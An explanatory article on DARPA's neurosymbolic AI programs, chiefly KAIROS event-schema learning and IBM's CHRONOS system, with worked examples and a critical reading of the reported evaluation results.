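# DARPA's neurosymbolic AI programs: KAIROS, ASKE and ANSR

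## Why DARPA tried to combine rules with learning

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. It mainly pays universities and companies to work on a problem for a few years. Since 2018 it has run several programs on neurosymbolic AI, also called hybrid AI, which combines neural networks that learn from data with symbolic AI that works on rules, logic, graphs or equations a person can read. KAIROS used templates of typical events to make sense of the news. ASKE turned scientific papers and computer code into working models. ANSR sought autonomous systems, such as drones, with evidence that they would behave safely. DARPA expected the readable part to make these systems more trustworthy than learning alone would. There is a fair amount of public evidence on whether it did, though less than one would want.

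### Rules, networks and how each fails

Tax preparation software is a symbolic system. Tax lawyers and accountants restate the tax code as rules of the form "if the filer has a dependent child and earns less than this amount, subtract that credit", and the program applies them to the figures a user types in. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) describes symbolic systems as a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, plus a reasoning engine that draws conclusions from them by logic. A filer who doubts the result can trace it rule by rule. When the law changes, a programmer edits the matching rule.

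A neural network that recognizes handwritten digits has no rule for what a 7 looks like. Its input is the brightness of each pixel in an image, and it passes those numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the unit's inputs, the w's are adjustable weights, b is an adjustable constant and f is a fixed function. The last layer gives one score per digit, and the highest score wins. The weights start out random, so the first answers are wrong. For each training image, software compares the scores with the correct label, works out which way to move every weight to bring the two closer, and moves it slightly. John Launchbury (2017), in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of repetitions at 50,000 to 100,000 and called such networks "spreadsheets on steroids". He was then director of DARPA's Information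 Innovation Office, the home of KAIROS and ANSR.

Rules fail when the input is messy. In 2004 DARPA staged a race for self-driving cars over 150 miles of desert, and no car got further than eight miles. Launchbury traced the failures to vision software that could not tell a shadow from a rock. "Steer around rocks" is an easy rule to write, but nobody has a good rule for picking rocks out of an array of pixel values. Five cars finished the course a year later. Launchbury credited machine learning, although the teams had also had another year to work on everything else. Even where people can write rules, they may never be able to write enough of them. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's solicitation for the program, gives the example of Cyc, a long effort to write down common-sense knowledge. Cyc holds tens of millions of rules, but DARPA still judged it inadequate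 for many real-world tasks.

Networks fail differently. Launchbury's example is a photograph of a panda, which a vision system labelled correctly until an engineer used the network's own calculations to design and add a pattern too faint for people to notice. The system then answered "gibbon" with 99% certainty. Networks can also lose accuracy without a deliberate attack, when conditions differ from those in the training data, and DARPA listed both weaknesses in the ANSR solicitation. The cause of a failure is hard to find because, as *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) explains, a network typically spreads each human concept over many of its units, so there is no single faulty "panda" rule to look up. Engineers can retrain the network on the cases it got wrong, but this does not guarantee that the defect goes away.

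DARPA also argued in 2022 that the industry's habit of building ever larger models was unsustainable and did not suit a military short of data and computing power. The forecast about scaling was wrong, as companies kept building larger models and the Pentagon became a customer. Vincent Carchidi, in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, reports a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025 and equivalent ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI the next month. DARPA's stronger argument, that learned systems lack transparency and guarantees, does not depend on that forecast.

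### The three waves

Launchbury fitted both kinds of failure into an account of AI as three waves. He began describing AI this way in 2015, partly to put his office's research portfolio in context, according to *The Trajectory of AI* from Galois, the software company he founded. The first wave is handcrafted knowledge, like the tax program, and the second is statistical learning, like the digit network. In the third, which he called contextual adaptation, a system would build models that explain what it observes and reason with them. A third-wave digit reader would model how the hand moves to form each numeral, and could learn a new numeral from one or two examples. Asked why it labelled a picture "cat", a third-wave system could point to ears, paws and fur, while a second-wave system could give only a high probability.

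DARPA (2018) dated the first wave, handcrafted knowledge, to the 1960s through the 1980s and the second, machine learning, to the 1990s onward, and called the third wave "emerging." These dates mark when each approach dominated, since Hagos and Rawat trace both symbolic AI and neural networks to the 1950s and 1960s. Launchbury insisted that first-wave methods were still useful, citing a then-recent DARPA contest in which such programs found security holes in software. His remark that second-wave systems have minimal ability to reason is out of date. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, are second-wave systems by his definition. They now work through long and difficult arguments, though whether anyone can check those arguments mechanically is a separate question.

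Neurosymbolic AI is only one route to the third wave. Launchbury wrote that the first two waves "by themselves are not going to be sufficient" and that DARPA needed to bring them together, and Carchidi reads ANSR as an attempt to do that. But DARPA also funded other approaches. Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, told a Senate subcommittee that DARPA had more than 24 programs pushing beyond the second wave, in connection with AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion. Some of them, such as one on networks that keep learning without forgetting, did not center on symbols. Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, also argued that writing rules by hand is costly, as is collecting and labelling training data. KAIROS was meant to address both problems. On its program page, *KAIROS*, DARPA explains that systems with handwritten event templates could not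 scale to real-world data, while machine learning needed too many hand-labelled examples to be practical.

### Three ways to combine them

Researchers do not agree on how to define or classify neurosymbolic systems. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) prefers a strict definition, in which learning and logical reasoning share one principled framework, but acknowledges that people also use the term for many looser combinations. DARPA's programs include many of these looser combinations. The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a much-cited classification based on whether the neural or symbolic part contains or feeds the other, but *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) reports that the field has not settled on a single scheme. For judging whether a system can be trusted, the most useful question is what its symbolic part does.

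Learning can produce the symbols that the rules use. Suppose a network reads the handwritten amounts on a scanned tax form and passes them to the tax program. The rules then work on clean, readable data that nobody had to type. But if the network misreads 31,000 as 81,000, the program will correctly apply the law to the wrong income. Much of KAIROS and ASKE works this way, with learned software extracting events or equations from documents into a readable structure.

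Symbols can also constrain the learning. Suppose the form has two boxes with one handwritten digit each, and a printed total of 8. Nobody has labelled the digits, but everybody knows that the boxes must add up to the total. Let p₁(d) be the probability that the network gives to digit d in the first box, and p₂(d) the same for the second. The probability that the network's reading obeys the rule is

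P(total = 8) = p₁(0)p₂(8) + p₁(1)p₂(7) + … + p₁(8)p₂(0)

and training adjusts the weights to raise it. Say the network gives 0.6 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 2 in the first box, and 0.7 to a 5 and 0.3 to a 6 in the second. Then P is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. Raising p₁(3) a little raises P by 0.7 times as much, and raising p₁(2) by only 0.3 times as much, so training pushes the first box toward 3. The rule has done a teacher's work. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, presents DeepProbLog, a system that trains networks and probabilistic rules together in this way, as proof that such a combination is possible. The method has a weak spot, which is that 2 and 6 satisfy the rule as well as 3 and 5 do. Only many varied examples rule out the wrong reading, and obeying the rule in training does not oblige a network to obey it on a new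 form.

The remaining option is to leave the network unchanged and have a symbolic checker test what it proposes. The software accepts a reading of the form only if the boxes match the printed total, and otherwise sends the form to a clerk. On a drone, the network proposes a maneuver, the checker calculates whether it would bring the drone too close to an obstacle, and a simple safe action replaces any maneuver that fails. Nobody has to understand the network for this to work, but the checker is only as good as its information about the obstacles. An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, built such monitors and recovery routines for systems with learned parts. DARPA concluded in the ANSR solicitation that they kept operation safe, but that a brittle network set off the fallback so often that the machine could fail its mission.

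Real systems mix these arrangements and can be hard to classify. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a symbolic system helped by neural networks, because its networks guide a search through possible moves. One could just as easily say that the search tests the moves the networks suggest.

### How a DARPA program runs

A DARPA program starts with a program manager, who frames the problem, and a public solicitation that invites researchers to bid. ANSR followed the usual pattern. DARPA published the solicitation on June 1, 2022, with proposals due on July 26, and split the work into four technical areas (TAs): new algorithms, methods of assurance, a platform with realistic missions, and evaluation. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the winning teams, called performers, which include the University of California, Los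 Angeles, SRI International, Carnegie Mellon and Collins Aerospace. The plan had three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, each ending in a demonstration. The solicitation also lists numerical targets, which DARPA may use to decide whether to continue funding.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory handles evaluation as a red team, meaning that it tries to find where the other teams' claims fail. It is an outside tester in that it does not grade its own algorithms, but it is still a DARPA performer. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach as an alternative to scaling, and one of the laboratory's researchers co-wrote it with two ANSR program managers, Alvaro Velasquez and Sandeep Neema. These ties do not make the tests unsound, but a published result that includes its method deserves more weight than an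 announcement of success. Performers must give DARPA papers, source code and regular progress reports, and the papers usually matter most to outsiders.

ASKE was part of AI Exploration, a fast-track scheme that gives a team about 18 months to show whether an idea is feasible. A typical DARPA program takes four years, according to DARPA's *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021), which also announced ASKEM, ASKE's full-size successor. DARPA (2022) set ASKEM's length at 42 months when it named the teams. One performer's contract ran to January 2026, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project*. KAIROS opened with DARPA's *Generating Actionable Understanding of Real-World Phenomena with AI* (2019). CLARA, the newest of the five programs, opened in 2026, and DARPA (2026) later moved its target start to June 22 of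 that year.

| Program | Opened | Planned length | What DARPA asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKE (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction) | August 2018 | About 18 months | Tools that extract knowledge from papers and code and build it into scientific models |
| KAIROS (Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas) | January 2019 | Two stages of work; now complete | Learned event templates that help analysts find and predict complex events |
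| ASKEM (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling) | December 2021 | 42 months; teams named September 2022 | Maintainable, traceable models, chiefly of epidemics and space weather |
| ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) | June 2022 | 48 months; teams named September 2023 | Hybrid algorithms for autonomous missions, with evidence of safety |
| CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) | February 2026 | 24 months | Systems built from learned and logical parts whose outputs come with proofs |

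### What "trustworthy" means

In the ANSR solicitation, DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions. It must be robust, so that its performance holds up under both changes that experts in the field would expect and changes that an adversary designs. It must be supported by an assurance framework, which collects and analyzes different kinds of evidence (proofs, simulations, test results) so that people can judge the system's safety and risk. And it must be predictable against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A robust surveillance drone, for example, would fly about as well through smoke or past a decoy as it did in training. Its assurance framework would contain the proofs and trials that support the claim that it avoids collisions. Its specification might include "stay ten meters from every building", which would let an observer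 tell in advance what the drone will not do.

DARPA described trustworthiness as "challenging to quantify" in the same document and made measuring it a research task for the evaluation team. For testing, it reduced the definition to two criteria: acceptable performance when events depart from the plan, and behavior that an assurance argument makes transparent and predictable.

KAIROS and ASKE came earlier and had more modest goals. KAIROS, for instance, was meant to be a semi-automated system that brought events to a user's attention, with a human analyst still involved. The three conditions still apply reasonably well to these programs. One can ask whether an event template still fits news unlike the examples it was based on, and whether an analyst can trace an output to its source document and passage, known as its provenance. Predictability is the hardest condition to apply, because it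 is not obvious what the specification for an analysis of the news would be.

A system can also have a property close to trustworthiness without being trustworthy. Grosof distinguishes explainability, which is for human readers, from verifiability, which means checking an output automatically by way of a proof. Grosof's example is a pilot system for bank compliance with a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation W, which attached to each answer a proof that a compliance officer with no training in logic could follow. Such a proof shows that the answer follows from the rules and the recorded facts. If a clerk or a network recorded a fact wrongly, the answer may be wrong even though the explanation is just as clear. The digit network is right nearly every time but gives no explanation. A guarantee covers every situation within its stated conditions, including untested ones, but nothing beyond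 them. Engineers might prove that a drone will never come within ten meters of any building on its map, but the drone could still hit a building that the map leaves out.

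## KAIROS: learning event templates from news

KAIROS used schemas as its readable structure. A schema is a template for a type of event that lists its usual steps, their order, and the roles that people and things play in them. DARPA traced the idea to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who defined schemas in 1923 as units of knowledge that help people make sense of events. In DARPA's example of a trip to the grocery store, the purchase schema has an action (payment), roles (buyer and seller) and a time constraint (the cashier scans the items before the buyer pays). Schemas let people fill in what a story leaves out. If a neighbor comes home with bags of groceries, most people assume the neighbor paid for them. DARPA wanted software that could make similar inferences from the news.

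### From scripts to event graphs

AI researchers took up the idea in the 1970s. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson described "a predetermined, stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation", a definition that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) still used in *Open-Domain Hierarchical Event Schema Induction by Incremental Prompting and Verification*. Most events don't have such a strict order. *Schema Learning Corpus* (Chen, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) lists ten steps for a restaurant meal, from arriving to leaving. Regulars may skip the menu, and some restaurants take payment with the order, but the food has to arrive before anyone eats it. A schema has to record which orderings are strict and which are only usual. KAIROS teams mostly worked with graphs because a graph can record this difference and a single list can't.

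Programs were learning such patterns from text before KAIROS. In work from 2008 and 2009, Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky used software to find chains of events in newswire stories (Zhang, Tham and colleagues, *Human-in-the-Loop Schema Induction*, 2023). Each chain followed one person, such as a suspect, so the method suits a criminal case better than a corporate merger.

It is also hard to decide which events belong together. One common measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two events appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

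PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information overrates rare coincidences. If 1,000 of 10,000 news stories mention a chemical leak, 1,000 mention an evacuation and 500 mention both, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 5. If two odd events appear only once, in the same story, their ratio is 10,000, so the coincidence ranks far above the real pattern. *Decompositional Schema Induction and Prediction* (Van Durme and White, 2021), the final report of the Johns Hopkins University team in KAIROS, discusses this weakness and the opposite one in language models, which tend to predict whatever is most common. For example, a language model predicts that a person who has been arrested will say something, which is true but no use in a template. The team instead estimated how far one event causes another, and human judges found the results more plausible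 than a language model's.

### How KAIROS divided the work

DARPA had complained that hand-written schemas and hand-labelled data were hard to scale up, so KAIROS would first learn schemas from large amounts of data and then apply them to text, images and video in several languages. C4ISRNET (2019) reported a plan for four technical areas. *KAIROS Phase 1 Evaluation Source Data, Annotation, Assessment* (Chen, Tracey and colleagues, 2026) describes the two central ones. TA1 teams built libraries of schemas. TA2 teams extracted events, participants and relations from documents and used them to fill in the schemas.

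Suppose a TA1 team supplies a schema for a hazardous spill whose steps are a release, its detection, an evacuation, a cleanup and an inquiry. A TA2 system reads a dozen news items about a derailed tank car. It finds the release in an English article and the evacuation in a Spanish one, works out that both concern the same town, and matches each to its step. If the inquiry step stays empty, either no inquiry has begun or none of the items mentions it, and an analyst knows to look for one. CHRONOS, one of the KAIROS systems, applies schemas to news articles in roughly this way.

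The two halves needed a shared vocabulary, or ontology. In the first phase it had 67 event types, 24 entity types and 85 roles, according to *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction* (Dror, Wang and Roth, 2022). A step that fitted none of the types had to be put under the nearest one or be left out.

DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the Schema Learning Corpus to provide training data. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania group that collects and distributes language data, compiled it. According to Chen and colleagues (2024), the corpus holds more than 16.2 million background documents in English, Spanish and Russian. It also defines 100 complex events, meaning incidents made of many smaller events, in 12 domains that range from business to disasters. For each complex event, annotators wrote a profile of the typical steps, searched the web for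 documents that showed them, and linked each step to its evidence. For the step "Collect Physical Aid", they marked seven seconds of a video about floods in Doncaster, England.

The annotators labelled 2,499 mentions of events and relations in 346 documents. That is a tiny fraction of the corpus, which fits DARPA's view that labelling is expensive. Because the annotators wrote the steps first and then looked for documents to match, the labelled part shows what each step looks like but not how often it happens. Outsiders can now use much of this material. In June 2025 Chen, Tracey and colleagues released the labelled part, which covers 93 complex events, as *KAIROS Schema Learning Complex Event Annotation*. The Linguistic Data Consortium released the background documents in 2026 as *KAIROS Schema Learning Background Source Data*.

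Writing schemas by hand took less time than DARPA's complaint suggests. At Johns Hopkins, Van Durme and White had undergraduates with no computer science background turn the consortium's descriptions into 82 machine-readable schemas, using a tool in which typed blocks stack and nest. Each took about 30 minutes. The students then completed 150 more, at about the same pace, from bare sequences of events that software had mined from text. The 232 schemas took about 116 hours in total, not counting the time spent writing the descriptions. The University of Southern California's team also combined people and software, as Freedman, Hedges and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Event Schema Temporally and Transmodally (LESTAT)*.

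Matching the schemas to the news was harder. The Johns Hopkins team counted a document as covered if a single schema matched at least 90% of the events that software had found in it, ignoring order and participants. Among documents with ten or more events, the 82 schemas covered 20–25%, and adding the other 150 raised this to 27–31%. This small gain from nearly tripling the library supports DARPA's doubts about scale. However, the extra schemas were shorter, with a median of four events rather than six, so they were less likely to cover a long document.

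### Learning a schema from extracted events

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Future is not One-dimensional*, tried to learn schemas with much less manual work. Their Temporal Event Graph Model is a neural network that learns how incidents of one kind usually unfold, event by event.

Information extraction software produces the training data by finding events, participants and relations in documents. For each incident, it assigns every event and participant a type from the ontology and merges mentions of the same thing, so that "the plant" and "the factory" become one node. Another program estimates which event in each pair came first. The result is an event graph, whose nodes are events and participants and whose links are roles, relations and order in time. The software drops events that have no link to any other event and keeps only types, so "Residents fled Millbrook" becomes an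 evacuation with a group of people and a place.

The model treats each graph as something that grew one event at a time. G₀ contains only a start marker, and each later Gᵢ adds one event with its participants. The probability of the whole graph is

p(G) = p(G₁ | G₀) × p(G₂ | G₁) × … × p(Gₙ | Gₙ₋₁)

and each of these factors breaks down further:

p(Gᵢ | Gᵢ₋₁) = p(event type) × p(participants) × p(relations among participants) × p(time links)

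Each part depends on the graph so far and on the choices already made in that step. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize p(G) for the graphs extracted from the documents.

A spill graph might so far contain a release and its detection. To choose the next event type, the network averages the lists of numbers that represent these events and computes a score for every type. With only three types considered, evacuation might score 2, cleanup 1 and inquiry 0. The network raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum. Evacuation gets a probability of 0.67, cleanup 0.24 and inquiry 0.09.

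An evacuation has a role for the place that people leave. The network can fill it with a new place or copy one already in the graph. If the network copies with probability 0.9, and when copying picks the town where the release happened with probability 0.8, then the probability that people leave that town is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Copying connects the events into one story, because without it the graph could contain a release in one town and an evacuation of another. The network then predicts relations among the participants, such as that the fire department belongs to the town.

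The network predicts time order last because it helps to know which participants two events share. Links in time depend on one another. For example, an inquiry that follows the cleanup usually follows the release too. The network therefore learns several overall patterns of links and blends them instead of scoring each link alone. If it gives the link from release to evacuation a probability of 0.9, the whole step, leaving out relations, has a probability of 0.67 × 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.43. A graph neural network then updates the numbers for each node using those of its neighbors, so the choice of the next event reflects who did what, where and in what order.

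To print a schema, the software begins at the start marker and takes the most probable option at each step until it reaches an end marker, a method called greedy decoding. The printed schema is easy to read but omits the probabilities. In the spill example, it would show an evacuation but not the one-in-three chance that the network assigned to something else.

### How well the model predicted

Li and colleagues tested the model by hiding the last events of a graph and having it predict their types. They used an early release of the Schema Learning Corpus, a general corpus with a little over 80 kinds of complex event, and a second corpus of about 6,400 documents on bombings. Their main measure was HITS@1, the share of cases in which the model's top guess was right.

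On the general corpus the model scored 0.520. A sequence model, which treats an incident as a single line of events, scored 0.497, and sequential pattern mining, which looks for frequently repeated sequences, scored 0.478. Hand-written schemas scored 0.205. On the bombing corpus the model scored 0.741, against 0.513 for the sequence model and 0.222 for hand-written schemas. Modelling the graph helped much more on the bombing corpus, which has thousands of documents on one kind of incident, than on the general one.

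The abstract of the April 2022 revision of *The Future is not One-dimensional* reports that the paper's model beats human schemas and other baselines by more than 23.8% on HITS@1. No gap in the results matches this figure. The model leads the sequence model by 22.8 points (44% in relative terms) on the bombing corpus and by 2.3 points (5%) on the general one, so 23.8 may be a misprint for 22.8. The abstract of the November 2021 conference version gives 17.8%.

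Hand-written schemas did badly largely because of how the test used them. The software looked for an exact match between a sequence in the schema and one in the graph, then predicted the schema's next step. A spill schema might run from release to evacuation to cleanup. If the news reported a release, then injuries, then an evacuation, the software might find no match and make no useful prediction. If it did find a match, it would predict a cleanup even if the release had since caused a fire. The learned model uses the whole graph and can handle variants. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the schemas were accurate or how well an analyst would have done with them.

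The predictions that scored 0.520 and 0.741 came from the network's weights, not from the schema that greedy decoding prints. Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that probabilistic schema models of this kind adapt to partly observed events but are hard to interpret. An analyst who wants to know why the system predicts an inquiry can use the printed schema as a rough guide at best.

The model also scored lower on mean reciprocal rank (MRR) than on HITS@1, which cannot happen when each case has one right answer. MRR gives 1 for a right answer ranked first, ½ for second and ⅓ for third, and averages the results. The paper does not show the calculation, but the score is probably lower because a graph can have several last events. For example, if a spill ends in both a cleanup and an inquiry, and the model ranks them first and second, HITS@1 is 1 because the top guess is right, but MRR is 0.75, the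 average of 1 and ½.

Extraction was a weak point. Of the extraction errors that affected the learned schemas, 43.3% were mistakes about the order of events. This figure does not measure how often the schemas themselves were wrong. But mistakes about order carry over into training, and a schema is largely meant to capture that order.

### Language models as schema writers

By 2022 KAIROS teams had begun to use LLMs to avoid collecting documents. Dror and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave OpenAI's GPT-3 only the name of an event. GPT-3 wrote 30 news stories, 30 how-to articles and one direct list of steps. A ranking program kept the 30 texts closest to the topic, along with the list. Extraction software then found the events in these texts, kept those that appeared in more than one text, and joined them into timelines. Where two timelines had events in different orders, the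 software treated the order as unimportant.

GPT-3's invented texts suited the task because they stayed on topic. In one scenario, relevant events made up 12.5% of the words in these texts and 6.3% in real news. Dror and colleagues also wrote a faster program for putting events in time order, which reads a document once instead of once for each pair of events. It took 0.48 seconds per 100 pairs, compared with 89 seconds for the most accurate existing model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, was lower, at 0.768 against 0.821.

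They then repeated the last-event test on the general corpus.

| Source of the prediction | What counted as right | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Event Graph Model | Event type | 52.0% |
| Sequence model | Event type | 49.7% |
| Sequential pattern mining | Event type | 47.8% |
| Hand-written schemas | Event type | 20.5% |
| Schemas from GPT-3's texts | Same verb | 35.7% |
| Schemas from GPT-3's texts | Same verb or a synonym | 63.1% |
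| Schemas from GPT-2's texts | Same verb or a synonym | 45.2% |

Dror and colleagues call the 63.1% the best result and argue that naming a verb is harder than picking from a short list of types. But accepting synonyms makes the task easier, and the score nearly halves without them, so it is only roughly comparable with the graph model's. GPT-3's schemas also contained fewer of the events in the consortium's reference schemas (37.8% with synonyms, against 54.8% for the graph model).

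Testers compared 11 of the machine-made schemas with schemas by human experts. They judged the machine's more complete in four cases and the humans' in three, with four ties. According to the abstract, however, the machine's schemas did better in "the majority of examined scenarios". On average, 6.1% of the events in the machine's schemas were invalid, compared with 7.1% in the humans', but 22.9% of the machine's relations were invalid, compared with 15.4% of the humans'. Extraction again seems to have been the bottleneck. When one of the researchers extracted the events by hand from GPT-3's texts for ten scenarios, coverage rose to 68%, although that trial used a newer version of GPT-3.

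In 2023, Li and colleagues removed the extraction step and asked the LLM for the schema directly, in many small questions. For a spill, the program prompts the LLM for the major events, then for what happened before, during and after each one. Each prompt includes three passages from news articles cited on Wikipedia. The program adds a new event to the schema only if it does not duplicate another, belongs to the right part of the incident, and contains no specific names, places or dates.

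The program then checks the order of every pair of events. The researchers found that GPT-3 tended to answer yes whether they asked if one event happened before another or after it. So the program asks whether event A starts before event B, whether it ends before B, and whether it lasts longer, and averages the scores over different wordings. If A starts and ends first, A precedes B. If A starts first, ends later and lasts longer, B is part of A. Another routine removes loops, in which A precedes B, B precedes C and C precedes A. The symbolic checker tests the neural network's proposals only for consistency, so a schema in which the inquiry always comes before the cleanup would pass.

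Li and colleagues report F1 gains of 7.2 points for time order and 31.0 points for part-whole relations, compared with asking the same LLM for the whole graph at once. Both figures come from 18 scenarios whose reference schemas people made by editing the new method's own output, which favors the method. On 11 scenarios with independent reference schemas, F1 for events was nearly the same (41.7 against 41.8) and the gain for time order shrank to 2.3 points. The gain for part-whole relations remained large (38.9 against 12.0). An F1 of 13.5 for time order is still poor. People rated the schemas 4.5 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against 3.2 for those from an extraction-based method.

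In Zhang and colleagues' tool, a user corrects the output of each stage before the next begins. GPT-3 lists the steps of an event, reduces each to a subject, verb and object, and proposes links showing their order in time. Software then suggests matching entries in an ontology. Researchers who had written schemas by hand but had never used the tool tried it on five scenarios, including an evacuation and a corporate merger. They kept 50 of 52 steps and spent 10 to 15 minutes on each schema. They added or deleted 34 links, 16 of them in the merger schema, and the software offered a relevant ontology entry for only 26 of 57 events. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people are most needed for reasoning about order. The test did not measure how many steps both GPT-3 and the user had missed.

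### Whether the schema is still learned from data

A schema written by an LLM is learned from data only indirectly. Li and colleagues argue that a language model learns the typical course of events from its vast training text, and so already has the knowledge that earlier methods extracted from chosen documents. The schemas are good enough to make this plausible, but nobody on the project chose the training text or can look through it. A skeptic could check the Temporal Event Graph Model's schemas by counting how many spills in the source documents had an evacuation before the cleanup, but the same count in GPT-3's invented news stories would show only how often GPT-3 writes events in that order. The retrieved passages in the 2023 method add a little outside evidence, and removing them lowered the F1 score for events from 53.3 to 50.7.

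A schema written by an LLM is as readable as any other, so an analyst can still spot a step that looks wrong, but cannot trace it to a source and has to judge it from personal knowledge. This matters least for familiar events such as restaurant meals. Dror and colleagues doubted that their method would help an archaeologist plan a dig in unexplored territory, because GPT-3 would have read too little about such digs. Today's LLMs have read far more and reason much better than GPT-3, so they would probably write better schemas. The difficulty remains for events without much precedent, including some of the crises that intelligence analysts most need to understand.

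## CHRONOS: predicting what comes next in the news, and how KAIROS was tested

A library of schemas is of little use to an analyst without software that can pick the one that fits a batch of news stories and point out the steps the stories leave out. IBM Research built CHRONOS for KAIROS to do both. *CHRONOS*, a 2024 AAAI paper by Chang, Fokoue and colleagues, uses the 2020 oil spill off Mauritius as its running example. The system starts with a fixed library of schemas and about a dozen documents in English, Spanish or Russian, some of which may be off-topic. It produces a filled-in schema, in which each step either has a match in the documents or remains as a possible prediction.

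### From articles to an event graph

CHRONOS first translates the documents into English one sentence at a time. It records which original sentence each translation came from, because DARPA required systems to show provenance in the source language. An analyst can therefore trace a result back to a sentence in Russian.

Most of the later steps rely on a neural network that judges whether one piece of text implies another. The researchers built it by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, on pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To categorize a news sentence, CHRONOS pairs it with a short description of each category and picks the category whose description it implies most strongly. "Oil is leaking from the ship" would score high with "spill" and low with "election". Adding a category requires a new description but no new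 training, which suits an intelligence agency whose documents may be classified or too few to train on.

Finding individual events is harder because a sentence usually contains more verbs than newsworthy events. "Officials said they hoped to finish pumping on Friday" has four verbs and perhaps one event. A parser first breaks each sentence into actions and participants. For each verb phrase, CHRONOS then finds the closest entry in Wikidata, a public database of concepts, and keeps the phrase only if the classifier also assigned that entry to the sentence. Other networks merge repeated mentions of an event and estimate which events came first.

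The resulting event graphs are large. Across 34 test stories, CHRONOS extracted 2,557 events and 4,103 entities (people, places, organizations and so on), or about 75 events and 121 entities per story. The events belonged to 389 types, whereas the shared vocabulary in the first phase of KAIROS had 67.

### Choosing a schema and predicting the missing steps

CHRONOS scores every sentence in the event graph against the name of every schema and chooses the schema with the highest average score. If three sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for "hazardous spill" and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for "disease outbreak", CHRONOS chooses the spill schema because its average is 0.6 and the outbreak schema's is 0.4. An earlier version matched individual events first and worked upward to a schema. Chang and colleagues report that the simpler method avoids errors the earlier one made.

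The same classifier then scores each reported event against the steps of the chosen schema and keeps only the matches above the widest gap between scores. If an event scores 0.91, 0.86, 0.41 and 0.35 against four steps, the widest gap is between 0.86 and 0.41, so it keeps the first two matches. Because an event can match several steps, CHRONOS builds several filled-in versions of the schema and chooses among them. It marks a version down when the matches contradict the order of events in the news. It also gives extra weight to telling events. In a bombing schema, for example, a detonation counts for more than a journey or an injury.

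CHRONOS uses logic to make its predictions. A schema is a tree in which large steps divide into smaller ones, and each large step has a gate. An AND gate means that all the smaller steps happen, an OR gate means that at least one does, and an XOR gate means that exactly one does. For example, an illness that ends in either recovery or death would have an XOR gate. CHRONOS predicts a missing step only if the larger step above it is present and has an AND gate, because under an OR or XOR gate the missing step may never have happened.

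In the Mauritius example, the missing step was identifying lessons learned. Other steps under the same AND gate matched a sentence reporting that several countries, including France and Japan, were helping Mauritius, which had activated its national contingency plan for oil spills. CHRONOS therefore predicted that Mauritius and other countries would identify lessons from the spill. The matched steps are the justification for the prediction, and the sentence and its document are the provenance.

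An AND gate allows no exceptions, so it is wrong if some spills end without anyone drawing lessons. The Temporal Event Graph Model, by contrast, could give an evacuation a probability of 0.67. A step may be empty only because no article mentioned it, so a "prediction" may be about something that has already happened.

### How good the predictions were

Chang and colleagues tested CHRONOS on 34 stories that the Linguistic Data Consortium had prepared for KAIROS. They stopped developing it before they had access to 15 of the stories, including all those about coups, riots and spills.

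| Type of story | Stories | Right schema | Predicted events judged plausible | Predicted participants judged plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous spill | 3 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Disease outbreak (general) | 6 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Riot | 3 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Terrorist bombing | 10 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Disease outbreak (food) | 4 | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Terrorist attack (general) | 5 | 50% | 78% | 46% |
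| Coup | 3 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

CHRONOS chose the right schema for 32 of the 34 stories. In both errors, it chose the bombing schema for a mass shooting and then predicted events involving explosives. The paper gives the number of general terrorist attacks as four in the text, which fits the 50% accuracy for that category, but as five in a table, which the total of 34 requires. Overall accuracy is 94% with either count (31 of 33 or 32 of 34).

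The plausibility scores are inflated because Chang and colleagues counted a predicted event or participant as plausible if either of two annotators said it followed naturally from the general story. The annotators agreed on 88% of items, and the rule counted the other 12% as plausible. Requiring both to say yes would have lowered the overall rate by about 12 points.

A plausible prediction can also be false. Nobody checked whether Mauritius or anyone else identified lessons from the spill, and a prediction that vague would be hard to get wrong. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions can amount to common sense and say they would like to measure other qualities, such as whether a prediction is useful for deciding what to do.

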